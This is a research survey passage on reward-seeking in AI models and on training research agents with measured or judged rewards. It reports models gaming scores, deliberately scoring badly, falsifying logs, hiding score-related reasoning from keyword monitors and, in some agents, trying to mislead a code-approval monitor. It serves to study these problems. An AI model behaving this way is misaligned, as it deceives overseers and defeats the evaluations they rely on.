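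### Reasoning about how the score works

In March 2026, OpenAI published observations from the same o3 run, based largely on the model's written reasoning. It defines metagaming as reasoning about scoring or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario, such as whether hidden tests will run after the model submits its work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) notes that a metagaming model may still ignore the grader's preferences, so metagaming alone does not prove reward-seeking.

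Metagaming became more common during o3's capabilities training, in both alignment tests and difficult engineering tasks. In the alignment tests, the share of responses that mentioned a possible alignment evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%, although that stage of training included no alignment tasks. Metagaming also rose on a task where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase. The model also began using words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be checking it. OpenAI found these terms only through extensive manual review, so a monitor that searches for obvious words such as "reward" would miss some cases.

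OpenAI observed that the rate of successful reward hacking in the training tasks stayed very low. Anthropic's study also found no misaligned behaviour in some of its tests. A model can therefore come to reason a great deal about its score without often cheating successfully or showing the wider misbehaviour that Anthropic reported.

Later alignment training had uneven effects. The table compares the late checkpoint with the o3 that OpenAI released.

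| Test | Metagaming: late checkpoint | Metagaming: released o3 | Misaligned actions: late checkpoint | Misaligned actions: released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |
| Deliberately scoring badly | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

OpenAI does not yet know whether the apparent success in the last row means that the model acquired better motives or only that it stopped writing down its thoughts about the score. Golechha and colleagues saw something like the second possibility in a few runs. When they penalized their models for drifting from the starting model, the models more often cheated after writing reasoning that appeared to solve the problem honestly. Developers can also look for such thoughts in a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic results in which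 a monitor of this kind found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5 reasoned about being graded at significant rates, not always in words.

Metagaming is much rarer in ordinary use than in these tests. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in a separate sample.

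Evaluators still find cheating in finished models. When the independent evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model used intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. Højmark and colleagues note that METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that by December, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

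Such a fall could come from better rewards, from training against cheating, or from models being better at recognising tests. The last is hard to rule out. Golechha and colleagues found that telling a misaligned Olmo model it was being evaluated reduced its misbehaviour more than telling it to act ethically, although the effects were small and they tried this on only two models.

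## Research agents rewarded by measured results

An execution reward, which comes from running the proposed experiment, is a measured outcome even though the choice of idea is open-ended.

Developers can use this score to train a model, adjusting its weights so that it proposes better ideas. Or they can leave the weights unchanged and let an agent search by trying an idea, checking the score and choosing what to try next. Search has produced stronger results so far, but most of the search experiments also used stronger models.

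### How an idea becomes a score

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built two research tasks that a program can score. The pre-training task is to train a small language model faster, starting from the public codebase nanoGPT. The post-training task is to improve on GRPO, the algorithm described earlier, when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems.

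A language model writes each idea in ordinary language, and a second model or another copy of the first turns it into changes to the code. The system then runs the changed code on GPUs. On the post-training task, the reward is the trained model's accuracy on a set of validation problems. On the pre-training task, every run lasts 25 minutes and the reward is 1 divided by the final loss, a measure of prediction error. An idea earns 0 if its code fails.

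Si and colleagues found during development that models had several times changed the network so that it could see the tokens it was supposed to predict. To protect the score, the researchers locked the evaluation settings and added a test that makes the network predict one token at a time.

The score also depends on which model writes the code. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 implemented its own post-training ideas, 84% ran successfully, compared with only 42% when GPT-5 implemented them. A reward of zero can therefore mean that the idea was bad or that the coding model could not implement it.

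### Training raised the average but not the best

Si and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on these rewards with GRPO, using groups of 256 ideas for post-training experiments and 128 for pre-training experiments. Each pre-training experiment needed eight GPUs, so scoring one group in parallel took 1,024 GPUs.

The average post-training accuracy rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds, and the average pre-training reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds. But the best idea's score in each round showed no upward trend. Both averages stayed below the unmodified code's scores, which were 48.0% for post-training and about 0.307 for pre-training.

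Much of the gain may have come from more ideas running without errors. If every working idea had matched the unmodified code, a rise in the share of working ideas from 63% to 80% would account for the whole improvement in pre-training.

The reward also gave the policy little incentive to improve on the unmodified code. An idea that only matches that code's performance earns 0.307, and the best idea that search found on this task would earn 0.318. In a group where 80% of ideas match the unmodified code and the rest fail, GRPO gives each matching idea an advantage of +0.50. The best idea would get about +0.59, so training would reinforce it only slightly more.

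The policy settled on safe changes. At the start, 51 of the 128 pre-training ideas were versions of two simple changes, either swapping one standard normalisation layer for another or averaging the model's weights over recent checkpoints. By round 68, 119 of the 128 were. The policy's written reasoning also became much shorter. Ideas that followed long reasoning more often failed to run, so Si and colleagues suspect that training favoured short reasoning because it led to simpler ideas.

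They tried showing the policy its earlier results, rewarding longer reasoning, and penalising similar ideas. None clearly helped in the first rounds, but they stopped the runs early, so these remedies remain largely untested.

### Search on the same tasks

Si and colleagues also ran an evolutionary search on the two tasks, keeping the models' weights fixed. In each round, a model wrote some ideas by combining earlier ones that had beaten the unmodified code, and wrote others that were meant to differ from what it had seen. The search ran for ten rounds, with 50 ideas per round for post-training and 80 for pre-training.

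| | Post-training accuracy | Pre-training time to reach the target loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified code | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Evolutionary search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The best post-training result came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which removed two standard parts of GRPO and then tuned the settings. The human result is the best from students given the same assignment in a Stanford course, and the 0.6-point gap between the two is too small to mean much. On pre-training, search nearly halved the training time, but the record in a public contest was still about nine times faster.

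With GPT-5, search that used feedback from earlier rounds clearly beat sampling the same number of ideas independently. But only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving as the search went on, while GPT-5 and Sonnet levelled off early.

On the pre-training task, search also used only 800 experiments per model, compared with about 8,700 for reinforcement learning. But Si and colleagues searched with frontier models and trained a much smaller one, Qwen3-30B, so this doesn't show that search is the better method. A search with Qwen3-30B would have separated the effect of the method from that of the model.

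### Rewarding the best attempt

Reinforcement learning can improve the best result if the objective rewards it. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, trained GPT-OSS-120B on one problem at a time. They wanted one excellent solution to each problem, so the policy's average performance did not matter. They replaced the average reward with

$$J_\beta = \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

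where $R$ is an attempt's reward and a larger $\beta$ puts more emphasis on the best attempts. Each attempt's weight in training is proportional to $e^{\beta R}$. With $\beta = 200$, the record pre-training idea above would get about nine times the weight of an idea that matched the unmodified code. The method adjusts $\beta$ during training and often starts new attempts from promising earlier solutions.

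Each problem took 25,600 attempts and cost about $500. On a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955, where a smaller bound is better, the method reached 0.380876. The previous record was 0.380924, and the untrained model's best result with the same number of attempts was 0.380906. The method also produced a program for a common GPU calculation that ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry and 5,390 for the untrained model's best. In a second GPU contest, however, its programs were no faster than the best human entry.

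These results suggest that the flat maximum in Si and colleagues' experiment came partly from optimising the average. An objective that gives great weight to high scores could be risky for machine-learning research, though, because some scores are high by mistake. *AIRA_2* (2026) warns that bugs in an agent's code can inflate the validation score that guides its work. Mathematical bounds and program running times are much easier to check than validation scores.

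More frequent measurement can help too. *MLExpert* (2026) trained an agent to do machine-learning engineering and tested it on MLE-Bench Lite, a set of competitions that award medals. The agent won medals in 62.1% of cases before reinforcement learning. GRPO with one reward per attempt lowered this to 56.1%, while rewards for shorter stretches of execution, which also came from running code, raised it to 72.7%.

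### A more accurate verifier can narrow the ideas further

Ideas can also converge when the reward is a learned model's prediction of an experiment's result rather than the measured result. In *REI*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to propose improvements to software such as recommender systems. Their data came from code repositories, where later results show which past changes worked. They trained a verifier to predict those results, then trained the policy on the verifier's predictions.

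The policy's vocabulary stayed varied while its methods became more alike. Measures of variety changed by 2% to 8% for wording and by 18% to 29% for methods. Rewards rose on the training task but not on other tasks.

More accurate verifiers made the policy's concentration on one type of method worse. Zou and colleagues compared three verifiers that ranked pairs of ideas correctly 55%, 67% and 83% of the time. The most common type of method made up 49.1%, 58.8% and 62.5% of the policy's ideas, respectively. Verifier errors therefore can't be the main cause. If one type of method really scores better on average, an accurate verifier gives it more positive advantages, and each update makes it more common.

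Their remedy lowers an idea's reward if its type usually scores well, but spares the best idea of each type in the group. When they implemented the proposals in a real recommender system, the first proposal succeeded 69% of the time with the remedy and 68% without it. With three proposals to try, the success rate rose from 79% to 83%. Variety seems to help more when a developer can run several experiments.

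### Nine agents and one number

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to search for ways to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. In this alignment problem, the weak teacher stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

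$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

The ceiling is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 75% has a PGR of 0.75. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion.

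Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days. Each ran its own experiments, shared findings and code with the others, and sent predictions to a server that returned the PGR. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

The comparison favours the agents in two ways. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set. Some of the 0.97 may therefore reflect selection for that particular data.

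Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to new data from mathematics and programming tasks, changing only the methods' settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The programming score was still twice the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made programming results worse. The gains therefore transferred partly to new tasks, and the extent depended on the method.

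One of the agents' methods failed to transfer to a production model. With Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system, it improved results by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they extracted the model's preferences too crudely for the method to work. Anthropic's summary describes the tested method as the agents' most effective, but according to the full report, it was one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested on a production model.

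When all nine agents started with the same instructions, they soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as training the student on its own predictions, even though nobody was training the agents' weights. They still reached almost three times the human baseline. Giving each agent a different starting direction, even a vague one, kept their ideas varied and led to faster progress and a higher final score. Reinforcement learning can narrow the range of ideas, but these agents were also copies of one model and so began with the same preferences.

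The agents could learn from more than the score. Wen and colleagues describe an idea that fails because a badly chosen setting makes training unstable. A search that uses only the score may abandon the idea, but an agent can find the cause in the training log, change the setting and try again. Wen and colleagues observed this in development runs, not in a controlled comparison.

### Ten alignment failures

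In an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used existing benchmarks as the score. They gave agents ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train a small open model to behave better. Each method could use about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a search lasted up to 48 hours.

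Three to five benchmarks measured each problem. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that a method closed. They then took the geometric mean of these shares, so a method could not score well by improving on one benchmark and neglecting the others. Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4, and a single share of zero makes the score zero.

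The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. They also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In most cases they also did better under Petri, a tool in which one language model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the response. This is stronger evidence of real improvement than the benchmark scores alone.

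The check for side effects was weaker. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered scores in general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following, but they used only 200 instruction-following prompts, so the check would miss a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Scores on these prompts fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. If the methods had no real effect on instruction-following and the results were independent, all ten scores would fall about once in a thousand times.

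For comparison, 28 alignment researchers each had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and each agent result was the best of roughly 150 methods. The highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good the method is. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat this as a direct comparison.

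For deception, the agents' lead over the researchers depends heavily on which results are compared. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%. The first figure is the average of the agents' final results over several runs, and the second is the average for six people's proposals. The agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal.

In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the model's alignment score on Petri reached 65%, close to the released model's 72%. The agent optimised the Petri score directly, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The released model's training also had to serve many purposes that Petri does not measure.

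### How often research agents cheat

The agents in the weak-to-strong study found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it could ignore the teacher. On programming, agents ran the code they were meant to judge. Others repeated training with different random seeds and kept the highest-scoring result, or inferred test labels from changes in the score. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but none of the researchers had predicted the exploits. New ones appeared after they patched the environment, and limits on submissions worked only when they were very strict.

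The follow-up had stronger defences. The agents submitted a trained model and never saw the test examples, and a monitor had to approve their code first. A second monitor read the 1,601 transcripts afterwards and found cheating attempts in 39 of them (2.4%). In about two-thirds of these attempts, the agent re-ran the same method to try to get a higher score by luck. In others, agents copied the format of a benchmark in the training data or tried to mislead the monitor that approved the code. Only one attempt reached the top three for its problem, and none produced a reported result.

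The 2.4% is probably a lower bound, because the monitor was the same model as the agents and relied partly on their written reasoning. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, though a more strongly reward-seeking agent might.

Rates of reward hacking can be much higher when cheating is easy. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven frontier agents data-analysis tasks with a planted shortcut. In one task, the training and test data contained records from the same sources, so an agent could look up a source's typical value instead of finding a pattern that works for new sources. Across all runs, judges classified 57.1% of final solutions as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the weak-to-strong study, had the highest rate, at 76.1%.

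In half of the runs, the agent was told only to raise the public score, so using the shortcut arguably followed its instructions. But an explicit rule against such shortcuts lowered the hacking rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Six of the seven agents showed signs of recognising the problem in at least 88% of the runs in which they hacked.

*BAITBENCH* put a temptation to cheat in every task and counted successful exploits, while Chen and colleagues blocked many exploits in advance and counted attempts. The gap between 2.4% and 57.1% therefore does not show that newer agents are more honest, since the environment may affect the rate of exploits as much as the model does.

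### Overfitting without cheating

An agent can also choose a method that suits the validation data by chance. *AIRA_2* cites earlier experiments in which choosing the final submission by its hidden test score, instead of its validation score, raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. Agents cannot see the test score in practice, so the difference reflects how often they choose the wrong entry when they rely on the validation score.

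Agents do not always overfit to validation data, though. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents improve models on eight datasets, then compressed each agent's strategy into a short prompt. Prompts of 32 tokens were largely enough for a fresh agent with no access to the validation data to reproduce the result. A prompt that short can carry little information about particular validation examples, so most of the gains must have been real.

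Bertran and colleagues also replaced the validation score with a single bit, which told the agent only whether it had beaten its previous best. The agents did at least as well as with full scores. With at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible sequences of feedback. With 5,000 validation examples, that limit guarantees with 95% confidence that the measured accuracy is within 4.7 percentage points of the true accuracy. The weak-to-strong study allowed unlimited submissions and returned full scores, so it has no comparable guarantee.

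Agents overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation data and told them to maximise the score above all else. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on hidden data. This gap disappeared when a fresh agent worked from the compressed strategy.

### Does the bottleneck move to evaluation?

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting. Their study supports this for problems that already have a usable score. The agents quickly produced more ideas than people could have tested by hand, and most of the difficulties were with the score. The researchers ran the search only on the chat task because the agents found too many shortcuts in the other two tasks. In the follow-up, optimising a single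 benchmark did not produce methods that generalised.

The claim is less convincing for research as a whole. On nanoGPT, the human record was far ahead of the agents of late 2025, even though the evaluation was clear. Anthropic deliberately chose a problem with one objective measure, which most alignment problems lack. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, argues that alignment research includes many tasks that are hard to supervise. Automating them could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. For such tasks, designing the evaluation may be most of the research problem.

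Even a good score does not measure whether an idea is new, so agents rewarded only by score have no reason to look for new ideas. In the follow-up, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used one published technique and 95% of those for power-seeking used preference training, though scores still rose. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an LLM judge considered novel, the agents found less conventional methods that scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In tests with Petri, the novel method was much better for power-seeking but worse for sycophancy.

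A score also doesn't measure whether anyone understands why a method works. Wen and colleagues warn that optimising only for outcomes could eventually produce an "alien science" of ideas that people cannot check. So far they have found the agents' methods understandable, and checking them took much less time than inventing them would have. Bertran and colleagues' short prompts also suggest that many successful strategies are simple. But a 32-token prompt works because its reader already knows the techniques it names. A truly new idea would need a longer explanation, so evidence from familiar methods is only weakly reassuring.

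Wen and colleagues suggest training agents to make their work legible. Chen and colleagues took a step in this direction by requiring the agent to write a short paper on each method before seeing any results, while a monitor checked that the code matched the description. This prevents the agent from inventing a rationale afterwards, but showing that the stated rationale is the real reason for the improvement would take further experiments.

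Finally, the metric may be the wrong one. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to train small models for particular benchmarks in ten hours on one GPU. One agent brought Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions, while Google's own trained version scored 67%. Google's version also had to hold conversations, follow safety rules and write, none of which counted towards that score. Across all the benchmarks, the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own versions. An alignment benchmark can be too narrow in the same way, and some failures are so new or rare that no benchmark exists for them.

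## Research plans and ideas rewarded by learned judges

An execution reward requires running the experiment, which takes too long for training if the experiment is a clinical trial or a year-long study. However, a supervisor can usually find faults in a research plan before anyone carries it out. Several groups have trained policies on this kind of criticism, using a language model instead of a human supervisor.

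### Rubrics taken from published papers

A judge needs some idea of what a good plan for a particular problem would contain. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra et al., 2025) takes this information from published papers. For each paper, a language model wrote a research goal describing the problem and constraints the researchers had faced. It also wrote a short reference solution and criteria for a good plan, ten of which were kept. One goal is to find a way to improve the documentation that language models rely on when they use software tools. Some of its criteria repeat requirements in the goal, such as full automation. Others reflect what the researchers worked out, such as the need to decide when to stop revising.

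The policy, Qwen3-30B, was given only the goal. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plans using the criteria and the reference solution, so it had more information than the policy but was no more capable. For each criterion, the grader listed which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan violated, for example by being vague or wasting effort. A criterion counted as met only if this list was empty, and the reward was the share of criteria met.

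In early runs, the plans became much longer. A longer plan is more likely to touch on any given criterion, and LLM judges tend to score long answers higher. Goel and colleagues therefore limited the plan to 750 words but did not limit the policy's reasoning. A plan over the limit lost one point, so its reward could not exceed zero.

To test the result, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans from the trained and original models for 100 research goals. Three experts judged each pair of plans, with 45 minutes for each judgement. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of judgements. All three preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals, and all three preferred the original model's plan for two.

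| What the experts compared | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Meets the goal's requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

The last two rows match a weakness in the grader. As training went on, the frozen copy rated the plans as more efficient in their use of money and effort, while Claude Sonnet 4, which Goel and colleagues kept as a reference judge, rated them as less efficient. After about 120 steps, the two judges' overall scores also diverged, and the plans filled up with superfluous detail. Goel and colleagues used the reference judge to help choose step 100 as the source of the plans shown to the experts. Without that judge, they might have trained for too long.

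The model seems to have improved mostly by learning general habits of good planning. A copy trained only on medical papers improved by 15% in relative terms on machine-learning goals, and it did better on goals from preprints in other sciences than a copy trained on such preprints. A panel of three frontier models graded these results, and its agreement with the human experts was modest, at 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

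In experiments with a smaller policy, both parts of the grading helped. The share of criteria met, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 12.0% to 29.7% with the full method, but only to about 20% when either the goal's own criteria or the general guidelines were removed. Training the policy to imitate the reference solutions lowered the share to 3.4%. The reference solutions themselves met only 24.1% of the criteria, although they summarised what the papers' authors had done. Goel and colleagues attribute this to vague summaries, so a plan that scores higher than the reference is not necessarily better than the original research.

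Nobody carried out the plans, so the 73.4% figure for better results is only the experts' forecast.

### Criteria that repeat the question

Some of these criteria may be too easy to meet. In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed a language model the questions and criteria from several datasets and asked which criteria it could infer from the question alone. It could infer 31% of the criteria in Goel and colleagues' machine-learning data and 34% of those in their data from preprints. A policy might satisfy such criteria by paraphrasing the question, unless the grader notices that the plan adds nothing specific.

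PaperGym avoids this by taking the question from a paper's goal and background, and the reference answer from its method and experiments. The share of criteria that a model could infer from the question fell to 3.7%.

Criteria that repeat the question can be useful, because a good plan has to obey the stated constraints, and the experts who compared plans saw the clearest improvement in following them. PaperGym's experiments also leave some doubt about how much the repetition matters. A small model trained on criteria written from the question alone scored 13.2 on a test of methods and 10.2 on a test of experimental design, compared with 12.3 and 9.3 when the criteria were written from both the question and the reference answer. Training on the two sets combined gave the best scores, 14.2 and 10.5.

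Wang and colleagues also compared PaperGym with RubricHub Science, another collection of scientific questions with rubrics. An LLM judge chose the best of three plans, one from each model. The model trained on PaperGym won 58% of the time, compared with 28% for the model trained on RubricHub Science and 14% for the untrained model. This supports the dataset as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the overlap between questions and criteria, because the two collections also differ in other ways.

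PaperGym also uses each rubric in two ways. In the first stage of training, the policy writes a plan without seeing the rubric, and a copy of the policy that can see it predicts each next token of the same plan. Training moves the policy's predictions towards the copy's, which gives feedback on every token. In the second stage, the finished plan is scored against the rubric, and the score is the reward. For Qwen3-8B, the average score on five benchmarks was 33.7 before training, about 35.9 after either stage alone and 38.6 after both. The policy seems to learn partly different things from the feedback on every token and the final score, although an LLM judge graded all five benchmarks.

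### Rubrics that change during training

A fixed rubric becomes less useful once the policy meets most of its criteria, and it cannot penalise tricks that nobody expected. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems in *DR Tulu* by rewriting the rubrics throughout training. DR Tulu is an 8-billion-parameter agent that searches the web and scientific papers, then writes a long answer with citations.

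A language model searches for relevant documents and then writes the initial criteria for each question. During training, it reads the policy's latest answers and adds positive and negative criteria. The positive criteria reward strengths or new information that the existing rubric misses. The negative criteria penalise bad behaviour, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations look accurate.

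Because the added criteria would soon become too numerous to check, the training program prunes them after each round. It deletes any that gave every answer the same score, since they add no training signal under GRPO, then ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps the highest. This is similar to what Razin and colleagues' theorem implies, that a reward should distinguish between the answers a policy currently gives. But a criterion that the judge applies inconsistently will also produce varied scores, so the ranking may keep some unreliable criteria.

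Renewing the rubrics raised average performance modestly, by up to 2 points, though the gap was still widening as training went on. The whole reinforcement learning stage raised the average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. The source of the initial criteria mattered about as much as renewing the rubrics. In shorter runs, the score was 56.7 with criteria based on a search, 55.6 with criteria written from the model's memory, and 54.8 with one general grading prompt, which was almost the same as before training.

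Shao and colleagues trained a copy on random rewards, a control that many studies of rubrics lack, and it did worse than the copies trained on rubrics. They also replaced the GPT-4.1 models that wrote and applied the rubrics with Qwen3-8B, the model from which they had built DR Tulu. After 1,000 steps, the score was 58.3, against 59.6 with the GPT models, so most of the gain did not depend on a stronger judge. However, the benchmarks also use rubrics, which may favour a policy trained with rubrics.

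Rubrics can also be based on people's preferences. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected experts' choices between two reports on each of more than 5,000 questions. They then trained a model to write rubrics, with a reward of +1 when a rubric ranked the preferred report higher and −1 when it did not. Part of the reward came from an LLM judge's assessment of the rubric. The trained model's rubrics predicted experts' choices on new questions better than generic rubrics or those from a model that was only prompted, and they also worked better as rewards for training report-writing agents.

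### How much of an expert's judgement a cheaper judge can learn

Rubrics are needed because experts can't grade every plan. Ye and Benton tested how close cheaper methods could come to expert grading. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 proposals for alignment research from two training programmes, about 300 for training and 60 for testing. For each proposal, the model had to write a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. The plan had to be detailed enough to carry out without further decisions, and the experiment had to be short enough to finish in about a week.

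A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, stood in for the human expert. It wrote a detailed critique of each plan and scored the plan from 0 to 100, where 50 meant the work of a median alignment researcher. The weaker judge was Haiku itself. In a second setting, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and judged them, and Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the human expert.

Ye and Benton used training directly on the expert's scores as the ceiling for comparison. This training required up to about 100,000 graded outputs and raised the average score the expert gave by 18 points for plans and 39 for stories. They reported every other result as a share of that gain, a measure called performance gap recovered.

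| Source of the training signal | Research plans, Haiku 4.5 | Stories, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's scores | 100% by definition | 100% by definition |
| Cheaper judge with the expert's prompt | 39% | 8% |
| Cheaper judge with rubrics | About 35%, with 30 times fewer expert gradings | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer |
| Cheaper judge fine-tuned on the expert's written feedback | 100%, with 10 times fewer | 100% with 3 times fewer; about 80% with up to 20 times fewer |

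Haiku was already a useful judge of research plans with only the expert's grading prompt. Training the policy on its scores gained about 7 of the possible 18 points before over-optimisation began. Ye and Benton checked the policy with the expert every 50 to 100 steps and took the result from just before the policy's score fell.

Opus compared its own critiques of ten outputs with the cheaper judge's and wrote rubrics to correct the differences. Ye and Benton tried several rubrics, combined the three that agreed best with the expert, and replaced them when the policy began to exploit them. For research plans, the rubrics did no better than the plain prompt, and later rounds added little. Showing the judge complete examples of the expert's grading mostly didn't help either.

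This seems to conflict with the success of Goel and colleagues' rubrics. One likely reason is that their rubrics contained facts about each problem, taken from a paper whose authors had already solved it. Ye and Benton's main rubrics described how to grade plans in general, which Haiku may already have been able to do. The measures also differ, so a 70% preference over the original model could correspond to a small share of the possible improvement.

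Ye and Benton succeeded when they changed the judge's weights. They fine-tuned Haiku to reproduce the expert's full critiques and scores, and collected new critiques of the policy's latest plans every 250 steps. In the story setting, they also tested whether the new critiques mattered by restarting the policy with judges from different rounds. Judges from the second and third rounds could bring the restarted policy to the ceiling, but the judge that had seen only the original policy's stories could not, so a judge needs examples of the outputs that training leads to.

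The written feedback appears to matter more than the score. A story judge that learned from the feedback without seeing any scores did as well as one that learned from both. When a judge was trained only to predict the scores, on as much data as the best version had, the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps in every round. Each update restored the judge's agreement with the expert, but the agreement soon collapsed again. Part of this difference may arise because the scores-only judge produced a number directly, while the others wrote a critique first.

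The method greatly reduces the number of gradings, but a tenth of 100,000 is still 10,000. Experts in the study by Goel and colleagues had 45 minutes to compare two plans. At that pace, grading 10,000 plans would take 3,750 hours. The method could suit a laboratory with a large budget for experts, but hardly a field in which only a few people can judge the work.

All these percentages are also measured against Opus's scores, which are assumed to be correct. Full recovery means that Haiku could learn to reproduce those scores, including any mistakes in them. Haiku and Opus come from the same company and probably score work in many of the same ways, so a human expert might be harder to imitate. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and they list using a model in place of an expert as one of the study's limitations.

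### Judges trained on citations

Judges can learn from the measurable effects of published research as well as from experts' opinions. A new idea's effects appear too late to serve as its reward, but a judge trained on the effects of earlier research can predict them, and the policy can learn from those predictions. This combines outcome rewards with a learned reward model.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations to train a judge. From 2.1 million papers, they made about 720,000 pairs from the same field and time, in which one paper had received far more citations than the other. The judge read the titles, abstracts and dates, reasoned in writing, and chose a paper. It received a reward of 1 for choosing the more-cited paper and 0 otherwise, so the judge was itself trained with an outcome reward.

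On 1,000 new pairs, the judge built on Qwen3-30B was right 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4, with no special training, scored 81.6%. A choice counted as correct only if the judge made it with the papers in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. The trained judge was just as accurate, at 83.1%, on papers published after its training data ended. These pairs are easier than the ones a judge has to compare when it provides a reward, because their citation counts differ greatly, while several ideas from one policy may be almost equally good.

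Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train policies that read a paper and propose a follow-up idea. The judge compares every pair of ideas in a group, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. With eight ideas there are 28 comparisons, and an idea that wins five of its seven earns about 0.71. The ideas in a group nearly always get different rewards, so training rarely stalls as it does when every attempt fails a test. However, the rewards are relative to the group, so the best of eight poor ideas still earns a high reward.

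*Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) objects that abstracts report results, so this judge may respond to wording that reveals how well the work turned out, which nobody knows about a new idea. The judge also compares papers with different goals, so it may learn which topics are popular instead of which approach to a problem is best.

Their own judge reads a research goal and a description of the idea, which a language model extracts from the paper with instructions to leave out the results. It predicts which of five classes the paper falls into, from almost no citations a year to 40 or more. After training on about 35,000 computer-science papers, it chose the right class 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing. Its prediction was within one class of the correct one 90.6% of the time.

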